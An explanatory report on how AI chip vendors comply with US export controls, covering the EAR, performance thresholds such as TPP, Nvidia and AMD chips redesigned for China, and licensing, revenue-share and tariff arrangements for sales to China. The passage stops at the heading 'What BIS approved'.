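# How AI chip vendors comply with national security limits on their sales

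## What do export rules require of companies that sell AI chips?

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models. Accelerators are dual-use goods, with both civilian and military uses, and the United States restricts who may buy the more powerful ones and what buyers may do with them. These restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Under the EAR, a vendor that designs chips or builds servers around them has to classify its product, find out where the product is going, who will use it and for what, and obtain a licence (BIS's permission for a particular shipment or transfer) wherever the regulations require one. These duties also apply to companies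 outside the United States, including the Taiwanese factory that makes the chip and the Malaysian company that resells it.

### Why a chip for chatbots is a security matter

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers and adding up the results, and running a finished model takes fewer of the same operations. An accelerator does this arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. It works the same way whether it is running a chatbot, a search for better warhead designs or a program that sorts intercepted phone calls, so a seller cannot tell by examining an accelerator whether its use will be military or civilian.

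When BIS (2023) revised its first accelerator controls, it explained that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology, and that China wanted the chips in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation to these concerns. (BIS's recent documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" for what older ones call "AI", after an executive order changed the term, but the chips are the same.) The 2026 rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show a customer, because BIS does not see the same threat in them. That exemption depends entirely on use, and a data centre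 that ranks videos today could train something else on the same machines next month. Compliance is difficult in large part because the vendor sells hardware but the law is concerned with what somebody will later do with it.

### From the designer to the remote user

The EAR place duties on whoever moves a controlled item and distinguish three kinds of movement. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item inside one foreign country. The end user is whoever finally uses the item, and the end use is what they use it for. Goods that only pass through a country count as going to their final destination, so a shipment to China that stops in Singapore still counts as a shipment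 to China.

Suppose a Californian company designs an accelerator that ends up in a Malaysian data centre. Export rules can apply before the chip is made, when the company has only design files. Nvidia and AMD do not manufacture their own accelerators. They rely mainly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Sending controlled design technology to Taiwan is an export. Releasing it to a foreign engineer in the Californian office also counts as an export, which the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) call a "deemed export".

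The foundry then holds the silicon wafers, and either the foundry or a separate packaging company cuts them up, joins the chips to their memory and tests them. The designer ordered the wafers and has a good idea of how many working chips exist. The foundry may not know who the chips are for, since a customer could place an order on behalf of a restricted company. In January 2025 BIS therefore began presuming that certain advanced logic chips shipped by a foundry or packaging company are restricted data-centre accelerators until the company shows otherwise. In an April notice, BIS (2026) described three ways to do so, which rely on BIS's approval of the chip's designer, on its approval of the packaging company, or on criteria that an "authorized" designer must meet. The November 2026 rule narrowed these routes for designers in countries that themselves need a licence to receive accelerators.

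Finished accelerators usually go next to a server maker such as Supermicro or Dell, which mounts them, often eight at a time, in a machine with its own processors, memory and cooling. The server maker is the exporter if it ships that machine to Malaysia from the United States, and the re-exporter if it ships from a plant in Taiwan. The chip designer knows which server maker bought the accelerators and how many, but it learns who the server maker's customer is only if someone tells it.

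A distributor may buy servers from the server maker and resell them to the data centre. When one Malaysian company resells servers to another, the sale is an in-country transfer, because the end user changes even though nothing crosses a border. The distributor must then work out whether it needs a licence. The chip designer may have no contract with either company.

The data centre's owner is the last to physically hold the chip, but the designer may still provide repairs, technical support and software updates, which can create legal duties. The EAR classify a software key, the code that lets a customer use hardware or renew the right to use it, in the same category as the hardware. If BIS later adds the owner to its Entity List, the list of organisations to which exports need a licence, the vendor may need a licence to send the next key.

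The last party in the chain is a remote user, who rents computing time over a network and never possesses the chips. Chinese companies have used foreign data centres this way to reach accelerators that they could not import. BIS (2026) said its November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The new licence requirement still applies to the hardware. It applies when the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. The data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if it takes on such a customer afterwards. But the operator keeps the customer list, and a chip designer several sales away cannot see it unless the operator shares it.

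### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The EAR cover an accelerator shipped from a Taiwanese foundry to a Malaysian data centre even if it never enters the United States. They do so through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain goods made abroad with US technology. The version of the rule for accelerators has a test for the product and a test for the destination.

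A chip meets the product test if it belongs to one of the listed accelerator categories and was made in one of two ways. It may be the direct product of listed technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as a Californian company's controlled design files. Or it may come from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is the direct product of listed US technology or software. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential machine of American design on the production line is enough. Advanced foundries depend on such machines from suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so the rule can cover a chip designed wholly outside the United States.

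The destination test covers any location worldwide. BIS's 2023 revision extended the rule from China to several groups of countries, and the text in force by April 2026 had no geographical limit. In November 2026, BIS removed most of the regulation around the test but kept its worldwide reach, as the law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

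The EAR also cover some foreign goods under an older rule based on their American content. A foreign-made product with controlled US parts generally comes under the EAR if those parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. The direct product rule has no such threshold, so a server maker cannot avoid it by adding non-US parts, such as Korean memory, to lower the American share.

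Many shipments of accelerators between friendly countries need no licence, even though they come under the EAR. The direct product rule requires a foreign company to check whether it needs a licence, just as an American company must.

### What the seller has to establish

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists the facts on which an exporter's obligations depend. Four of them do nearly all the work in a sale of accelerators: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (BIS adds a fifth, whether the other party supports weapons proliferation in some further way, for instance by financing it or forwarding freight.)

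The Commerce Control List sorts items into categories, each with its own code. Accelerators above certain performance thresholds fall under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, with related codes for products that also belong in another category. Sellers classify their own products but can ask BIS for a ruling, which BIS must give. If a seller misclassifies a product on its own, it still needs any licence required under the correct classification.

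The exporter next checks the destination. For most goods, this means looking up the country in a chart that shows whether the reason for controlling the item applies there. The most important group for accelerators is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the regulations repeatedly refer to "Macau or Country Group D:5". Since November 2026, sellers have also needed a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, meaning that chips move on to a place or user BIS has not authorised. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.

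Sellers must check a buyer's ownership as well as its location. Under the headquarters rule, a company based in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there, needs a licence to receive accelerators anywhere in the world. A Singaporean company with a Beijing parent therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose. Sellers must also check whether the buyer is covered by the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended this extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

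The rules can block a sale because of how the chip will be used, even if the sale passes every other check. Restrictions on users and uses apply to everything subject to the EAR, not just goods on the Commerce Control List, so a vendor that designs a chip to stay below the performance thresholds still has to check who will use it and for what. Many of these restrictions depend on the seller's "knowledge", which under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable as well as being certain of it. A seller that knows a violation has happened or is about to happen may not go ahead with the transaction.

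If a sale requires a licence and no exception applies, the seller files an application with BIS. How BIS reviews it can matter as much as the licence requirement. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application on its facts. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain accelerators for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement.

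### How the rules have changed since 2022

- October 2022: BIS introduces its first controls on accelerators for China, along with controls on supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.
- October 2023: BIS simplifies the performance test, covers more countries and adds the headquarters rule.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for accelerators.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
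- January 2026: BIS issues the H200 rule, which opens case-by-case review for certain sales to China.
- November 2026: BIS issues the remote-access rule and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule eighteen months before the rule's formal end, which made that period awkward for vendors. The rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, had also controlled the weights of some advanced models, meaning the trained numbers that make up a model. BIS dropped enforcement on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). But the text stayed in the regulations, mixed in with older requirements that BIS still meant to enforce, so some companies were unsure whether the headquarters rule had lapsed too.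 BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance saying that the requirement dated from November 2023 and had applied throughout, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Companies had complained about the rules' complexity from the beginning. One commenter on the 2022 controls told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand them, and another said tens of millions of products and components would need analysis or marking. BIS disagreed with the first commenter but simplified the calculations anyway. It was less willing to give companies more time, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. BIS applied the same reasoning to the remote-access rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after BIS filed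 it for public inspection, with a conditional 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way.

### Other governments' controls

A server that needs a US licence may also need clearance from authorities in other countries. Under the EAR, a company that complies with US rules must still obey the laws of the countries where it operates, and a foreign permit does not excuse a violation of US rules.

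Taiwan's export rules are especially important because so many accelerators are made there. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs plans to align these rules with the US foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with Washington. The aim is to block transshipment, which means sending goods through a third place on the way to their real destination. If the plan is carried out, Taiwanese officials could stop a suspect shipment under their own law before it leaves the island.

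Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that companies would need a permit to export high-performance US accelerators or move them through the country. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers the export, transshipment and transit of goods on Singapore's own control list. An EU regulation sets a common list of dual-use goods, and national authorities issue most of the licences. A German reseller that ships servers out of the EU therefore has to check both the EU and US lists.

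BIS also needs these governments' help with its own work. Its officials carry out checks abroad, before licensing and after delivery, and the EAR commit them to act within the host country's laws as far as possible. The November 2026 rule puts pressure on governments that do not help. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and is prepared to consider measures against them, including import restrictions, new licence requirements for accelerators and a lower standing in the US export control system.

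## Which chips are restricted, and how have vendors designed products to stay below the limits?

BIS restricts accelerators by performance rather than by name. Entries 3A090, for chips, and 4A090, for computers containing them, took effect on 21 October 2022, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A vendor classifies a chip by calculating one or two numbers from its specifications and comparing them with published limits. Vendors can do this calculation before they design a chip, and both Nvidia and AMD have designed accelerators for China that stayed below the limits in force at the time.

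### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Data sheets already include the doubling, so a vendor calculates TPP by multiplying the speed on its data sheet by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

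Accelerators usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which cancels this out. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Many data sheets also list a doubled speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data, but TPP uses the lower, "dense" speed. BIS takes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its published material, so vendors largely supply the evidence for their own classification.

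The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one packaged chip may contain several. The area includes every logic die with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which all leading-edge factories now make. The limits are:

| Entry | A chip falls under it if it has |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
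| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS set these limits in October 2023. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) changed only dates in a note for foundries, and Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 rule includes no change to the limits.

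BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 on a die of 826 square millimetres, a density of about 6.0. If a company split that design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, but the density would still be about 6.0 and 3A090.a would still apply. Four chips with a TPP of 1,248 each would not be restricted, because neither paragraph covers a chip with a TPP below 1,600.

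A chip's classification can also depend on how its vendor markets it. Neither paragraph applies to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker has not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS added this exclusion so that the limits would not cover more and more consumer products as they improved. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, had a TPP above 4,800. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with some processing units switched off and a TPP of about 4,700.

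For a server maker, classification usually depends on the chips inside the machine. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers that contained a single 3A090 chip, but BIS refused because exporters could then avoid the control by putting chips into larger products. Entry 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers, and BIS said it would classify other equipment, such as DNA sequencing machines and network security appliances, elsewhere. Some computers belong under another entry because of a different feature, such as encryption. For these, BIS added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries, so that the accelerator controls still apply to a server that also encrypts data.

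### The calculation for individual chips

Nvidia lists the 8-bit speed of the most powerful H100 as 3,958 trillion operations per second with sparsity. Speeds are half as high without sparsity, according to a footnote in Nvidia's data sheet. The dense speed is therefore 1,979 trillion, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit in 3A090.a. Using the sparse speed by mistake would give 31,664. A slower version of the H100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, has a TPP of 12,104.

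The same mistake would change how the rules treat AMD's MI325X. The case-by-case review that BIS opened in January 2026 for sales to China covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory or write to it.) AMD lists 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second for the MI325X, which gives a TPP of 20,919, or 0.4 per cent below the limit. Using the chip's sparse speed would give a TPP of nearly twice the limit.

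The table applies both sets of limits to several chips. The H20's specifications are those reported in the trade press.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Position under 3A090 | Below both January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 3A090.a | Yes |
| Nvidia H100, H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 3A090.a | Yes |
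| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Below the limits | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 3A090.a | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,919 | 6.0 | 3A090.a | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 8.0 | 3A090.a | No |
| AMD MI350X | 4,614 | about 55,400 | 8.0 | 3A090.a | No |

The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 but faster memory. AMD's own comparison fits these figures. In a press release on HPCwire, *AMD Delivers Leadership AI Performance with AMD Instinct MI325X Accelerators*, the company says the MI325X has 1.3 times the H200's memory bandwidth and peak 8-bit performance.

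The number format used to calculate TPP makes a large difference for the MI350X. Its 8-bit speed would give a TPP of about 36,900, close to the B200's. But AMD lists twice that speed for 6-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 55,365 (9,227.5 × 6).

The MI325X falls just below the 21,000 limit, but AMD could not have designed it to do so, since it launched the chip in 2024 and BIS published the limit in January 2026. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and it probably chose the figure with the MI325X in mind.

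### From the A100 to the H20

In August 2022, US officials told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. AMD received a similar instruction for its MI250. A rule issued that October replaced these individual orders with general limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the limits partly by China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces.

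The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 on an earlier version of the TPP scale and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition concerned training large models, which requires thousands of accelerators that continually send one another intermediate results. A slow connection, or interconnect, leaves them idle. The A100's interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and the H100's at 900.

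To stay below the limits, Nvidia slowed its chips' interconnects. The A800, which it disclosed in November 2022, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second but kept the A100's full total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed it. That mattered because the rule also covered chips that users could reprogram to reach the restricted rate. Nvidia followed with the H800, which cut the H100's interconnect to 400 gigabytes per second and left its TPP at 15,832.

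A slower interconnect makes training less efficient, but engineers can recover some of the loss by having chips communicate less or calculate while they wait for data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with software written to use the slower links efficiently. The 2022 limit had made training harder for DeepSeek, but the H800 could still do AI arithmetic as fast as the H100.

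By October 2023 BIS had concluded that some chips outside the original control offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It removed the interconnect test from 3A090 and relied on TPP and density instead. (BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the adopted text doesn't include it.) The A800 and H800 now fell under 3A090.a because of their TPP. Slowing their interconnects further would not have changed that, so Nvidia needed a chip with a lower TPP.

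Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the first test in 3A090.b begins. The second test begins at a TPP of 1,600, so the H20 also had to have a performance density below 3.2. It uses the same large silicon die as the H100, with much of the processing capacity switched off, and all 814 square millimetres count towards the area. Dividing its TPP by that area gives a density of about 2.9. A die smaller than 740 square millimetres with the same performance would have been cheaper to make, but the chip would then have needed a licence.

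Nvidia could also restore the H100's full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second in the H20, since BIS had dropped its interconnect test. BIS assesses each chip separately, so a server with eight H20s did not fall under 4A090, even though their combined TPP of 18,944 is higher than a single H100's.

AMD also tailored an accelerator for China, but US officials told the company it was still too powerful to sell there without a licence, Bloomberg reported in March 2024. AMD later sold the MI308, a reduced version of its MI300X. Chips in this family can have an advantage under the density test because they combine many dies. The closely related MI325X stacks 5-nanometre compute dies on 6-nanometre base dies, and both count towards the area because both processes use non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 3,500 would fall outside 3A090.b if its counted die area exceeded about 2,190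 square millimetres, because its density would then be below 1.6.

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD disclosed a new licence requirement for the MI308 the same month, and both companies warned investors of large write-downs. Officials imposed these requirements on the vendors directly, as they had in August 2022, and left the limits in 3A090 unchanged. This time they acted because of features that TPP does not measure.

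### Why memory bandwidth matters

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights from memory and perform roughly two operations with each weight. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes and perform about 140 billion operations per token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough for about 57 tokens, while its processing units could handle more than 2,000, so memory speed limits how fast it generates text for a single user. An H100 can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic per second but would produce only about 48 tokens per second, because its memory is slower.

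Companies that run models reduce this bottleneck by serving many users together. Once the chip has read a weight, it can use it for every user's next token. Adding users increases the arithmetic but not the reading, so at some point the processing units become the limit. For the model above, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. The H20 stays ahead up to about 44 users and then falls far behind. These figures leave out the memory each user's conversation takes up, which would change the exact numbers, but they show how a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP can outperform it at some work.

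Arithmetic matters far more in training, because the chip processes long stretches of text at once, much as if it were serving a very large number of users. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100. TPP was therefore a sensible measure for a rule meant to slow the training of large models, and BIS described the 2023 changes to 3A090 as ensuring control of chips for AI training.

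The distinction between training a model and running it has since become less clear. Companies now do much of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from the successful ones. The H20's memory makes it well suited to producing those answers.

BIS did control fast memory sold separately. Since December 2024, paragraph 3A090.c has required a licence to sell high-bandwidth memory to China if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of package. But the paragraph excludes memory that shares a package with a processor when the package's main function is processing. Until April 2025, a Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 containing memory that it would have needed a licence to buy separately.

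In January 2026 BIS added memory bandwidth to the conditions for case-by-case review. That makes it harder for vendors to offset a low TPP with faster memory, although they can still make other trade-offs. BIS also requires applicants to report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption, but doesn't limit any of them.

### Compliance or circumvention?

On one view, a company that designs a chip to stay below a published limit is doing what the government has asked of it. The limit sets what vendors may sell without permission, and they can hardly be expected to obey a stricter one that nobody has written. BIS also had ample opportunity to foresee the results, because it worked out the definition of TPP with a technical advisory committee that it uses to consult industry. When a commenter argued that companies' sophisticated compliance programmes made additional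 controls unnecessary, BIS answered that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written". BIS meant this as a reason to write more rules, but it also supports the vendors' position, because it implies that closing gaps in the rules is the government's job.

Critics of the redesigned chips point out that the H800 gave Chinese companies the H100's full TPP a few months after BIS had restricted the H100 on security grounds. BIS took a year to close that gap and another eighteen months to act on the H20, and Chinese companies could legally buy the redesigned chips in the meantime. If vendors can design a product faster than the government can revise a rule, a published limit may only delay sales of a capability.

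In early December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies at a defence conference that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that enabled China to do AI, the government would control it "the very next day". About a week later, she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", except for the most powerful ones, which could train frontier models. The two statements are compatible if she objected to what a redesigned chip can do, rather than to redesign itself.

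By that standard, the H800 is harder to defend than the H20, though both were lawful when Nvidia introduced them. The H800 had all of the H100's processing performance and only somewhat slower interconnect, so it was still a strong chip for training, which the 2022 and 2023 controls were chiefly meant to hinder. The H20 had 85 per cent less processing performance than the H100. Its strength was in running models, which BIS had not tried to limit in the same way. Nvidia took advantage of that gap, but BIS had created it by choosing a measure that reflected a chip's usefulness for training much better than its usefulness for running models.

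The direct orders of April 2025 are harder to design around, because they cover anything comparable to a named product. They are also less predictable, so a vendor can spend a year developing a chip and building up stock, then learn that it needs a licence.

The January 2026 rule keeps numerical limits but makes it hard for vendors to sell China a new chip designed to fit them. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to US customers. An accelerator designed only for China would fail both conditions. Applicants must also explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent US laboratory must test samples before export, so BIS no longer has to rely on the vendor's data sheet alone.

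## How does a vendor get permission to sell AI chips to China?

A vendor that wants to sell a restricted accelerator to a Chinese company applies to BIS for a licence, and BIS decides after consulting other US government departments. Since January 2026 BIS has considered some of these applications case by case if the vendor certifies certain facts about the chip, its American sales and the buyer. The buyer may then need permission from the Chinese government, which restricts imports of the same chips. By May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 accelerators for Chinese buyers, but only a small share had reached mainland China by November.

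### Filing and review

Only a person or company in the United States may apply to export goods from the country, so the applicant is usually the chip designer or server maker that will ship them. It files through SNAP-R, BIS's online licensing system. It must give the item's classification, quantity and value, what the buyer will use it for, and the companies that will handle it on the way. If Nvidia sells H200s to Alibaba through a distributor, it has to name both. A false statement on the form is itself a violation. Congress has barred BIS from charging for applications.

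The January 2026 rule doesn't name the "reviewing agencies" it mentions, but a 1995 executive order gives the Departments of Defense, State and Energy the right to review applications. BIS has nine days to pass an application on, and each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS treats a department that doesn't respond as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee, whom the Commerce Department appoints, decides. No department has a veto, but one that still objects has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes. It can then appeal to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President. The process should take at most 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant.

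A licence covers only the goods, quantities and parties named in it. BIS can attach conditions, such as barring the buyer from reselling the chips, and the vendor must send these in writing to whoever has to follow them.

### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China, the market it had designed the chip for. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted, and AMD said much the same about its MI308. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Neither chip had changed, but in three months the government had gone from treating the H20 as a security risk to treating it as something it could trade.

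BIS began issuing the licences in August. News organisations reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the sales. President Trump confirmed the agreement and said he had first asked for 20 per cent. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15 per cent or more but had not published any regulation requiring it.

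The government would have had difficulty writing one. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exported cargo because it depended on the cargo's value rather than the services the exporter used. A percentage of revenue is also based on value rather than services, and it looks much like the licence fee that Congress has prohibited. The government could reply that both companies agreed to pay, but a company that cannot sell without a licence would find it hard to refuse, and once it has the licence it has little reason to sue.

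The arrangement raised little money because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

### The H200 and the 25 per cent charge

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent. The decision followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The charge is legally a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China, though many reports describe it as a cut of Nvidia's sales.

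Under the January 2026 rule, BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A vendor that wants to ship accelerators to China directly from a foreign plant still faces a presumption of denial. Chips made in Taiwan therefore go first to the United States, where the importer pays the tariff and a laboratory tests samples, and then to China.

Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect. He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. Because the tariff applies to imports, it formally avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes. But the proclamation exempts chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are imported only to be re-exported. An opponent could reasonably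 argue that it is an export tax collected at import. The companies that pay it are best placed to challenge it in court, but they depend on the government for their licences.

The tariff is due when a chip is imported, whereas the share of revenue under the H20 arrangement is due only after a sale. The tariff depends on the chip's declared value, so an importer would owe $6,000 on a chip declared at $24,000, even if the Chinese customer never receives it.

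### Conditions that a vendor can check in its own records

The January rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, but only if the vendor supplies a set of certifications or commits to supplying them before export. Under the second option, BIS can approve a sale before the vendor has finished proving that it qualifies. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year and said it would routinely check the certifications.

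The certifications about the chip itself are the easiest to trust. An independent laboratory checks the chip's specifications by testing a sample it chooses from every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and a vendor that was using it loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. The tests show whether a shipment contains the chips the vendor described, but not where those chips will be a year later.

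The vendor must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any US customer's order for any of its advanced chips, and that production for China won't take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users. Nvidia therefore has to consider its newer Blackwell chips as well as its supply of H200s. It knows its own orders and how many wafers it has booked at TSMC, but it is much harder to establish what TSMC would have made with the same capacity without the Chinese orders, particularly because the H200 and Blackwell come from closely related production processes. The capacity condition covers only foundries, although fast memory can be just as scarce.

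The cap on sales to China is half of what the vendor has shipped to US customers. BIS's introduction to the rule counts chips, but the regulation itself measures both sides in total TPP. For a single product the two methods give the same answer. Suppose a vendor has shipped 800,000 chips, each with a TPP of 15,832, to American customers since the product's launch:

- US total: 800,000 × 15,832 = 12,665,600,000
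- Cap for China and Macau: half of that, or 6,332,800,000
- In chips: 6,332,800,000 ÷ 15,832 = 400,000

If the vendor has already exported 250,000 of these chips to China, it can export another 150,000. Every two further sales in the United States raise the cap by one chip, so the cap stops rising when American customers switch to a newer model. The regulation does not specify how to count chips that BIS has approved but the vendor has not yet shipped, which matters when the vendor has several applications pending.

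A chip designer knows how many chips it has sold to American companies, but only chips for use in the United States raise its cap on sales to China. Many chips go to server makers, who may export the finished servers. If a server with eight chips is sold in California but ends up abroad, the designer may still count those chips as used in the United States, which would allow it to sell four more to China.

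### Conditions that rest on the buyer's word

The vendor has to confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must also confirm that no party to the sale is on the Entity List and that no barred party will get remote access to the chips. The vendor can check names against public lists, but to judge the buyer's intentions it relies mostly on the buyer's own statements and whatever it can learn about the buyer's business.

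BIS also asks who will use the chips remotely. The vendor obtains a description of how the buyer screens its customers and sends it to BIS with an account of the buyer's physical security. The vendor must also list any intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. For a Chinese cloud company, that could be nearly every customer it plans to serve with the chips. The vendor gets the names from the buyer and cannot independently check whether the list is complete. A listed customer could also be renting computing time for somebody else.

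Buyers that rent out computing power face two further restrictions. They may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. They also may not give a barred party remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

These restrictions are hard to reconcile with how Chinese AI companies work. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it trained one of them on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would seem to give many undisclosed users access to them. A public chatbot poses a similar problem, because a soldier can open an account as a private individual. The vendor must verify compliance, "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice means asking the buyer. Inspecting the data centre would not help much, since the chips could be where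 they should be while a barred customer used them remotely.

The certifications are therefore most reliable on the chips' technical specifications, which matter less to the purpose of the controls than whether the chips help the Chinese military. A laboratory can measure memory bandwidth to within a few per cent, but how the chips are used depends on a company that the vendor wants as a customer and cannot supervise.

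### What BIS approved

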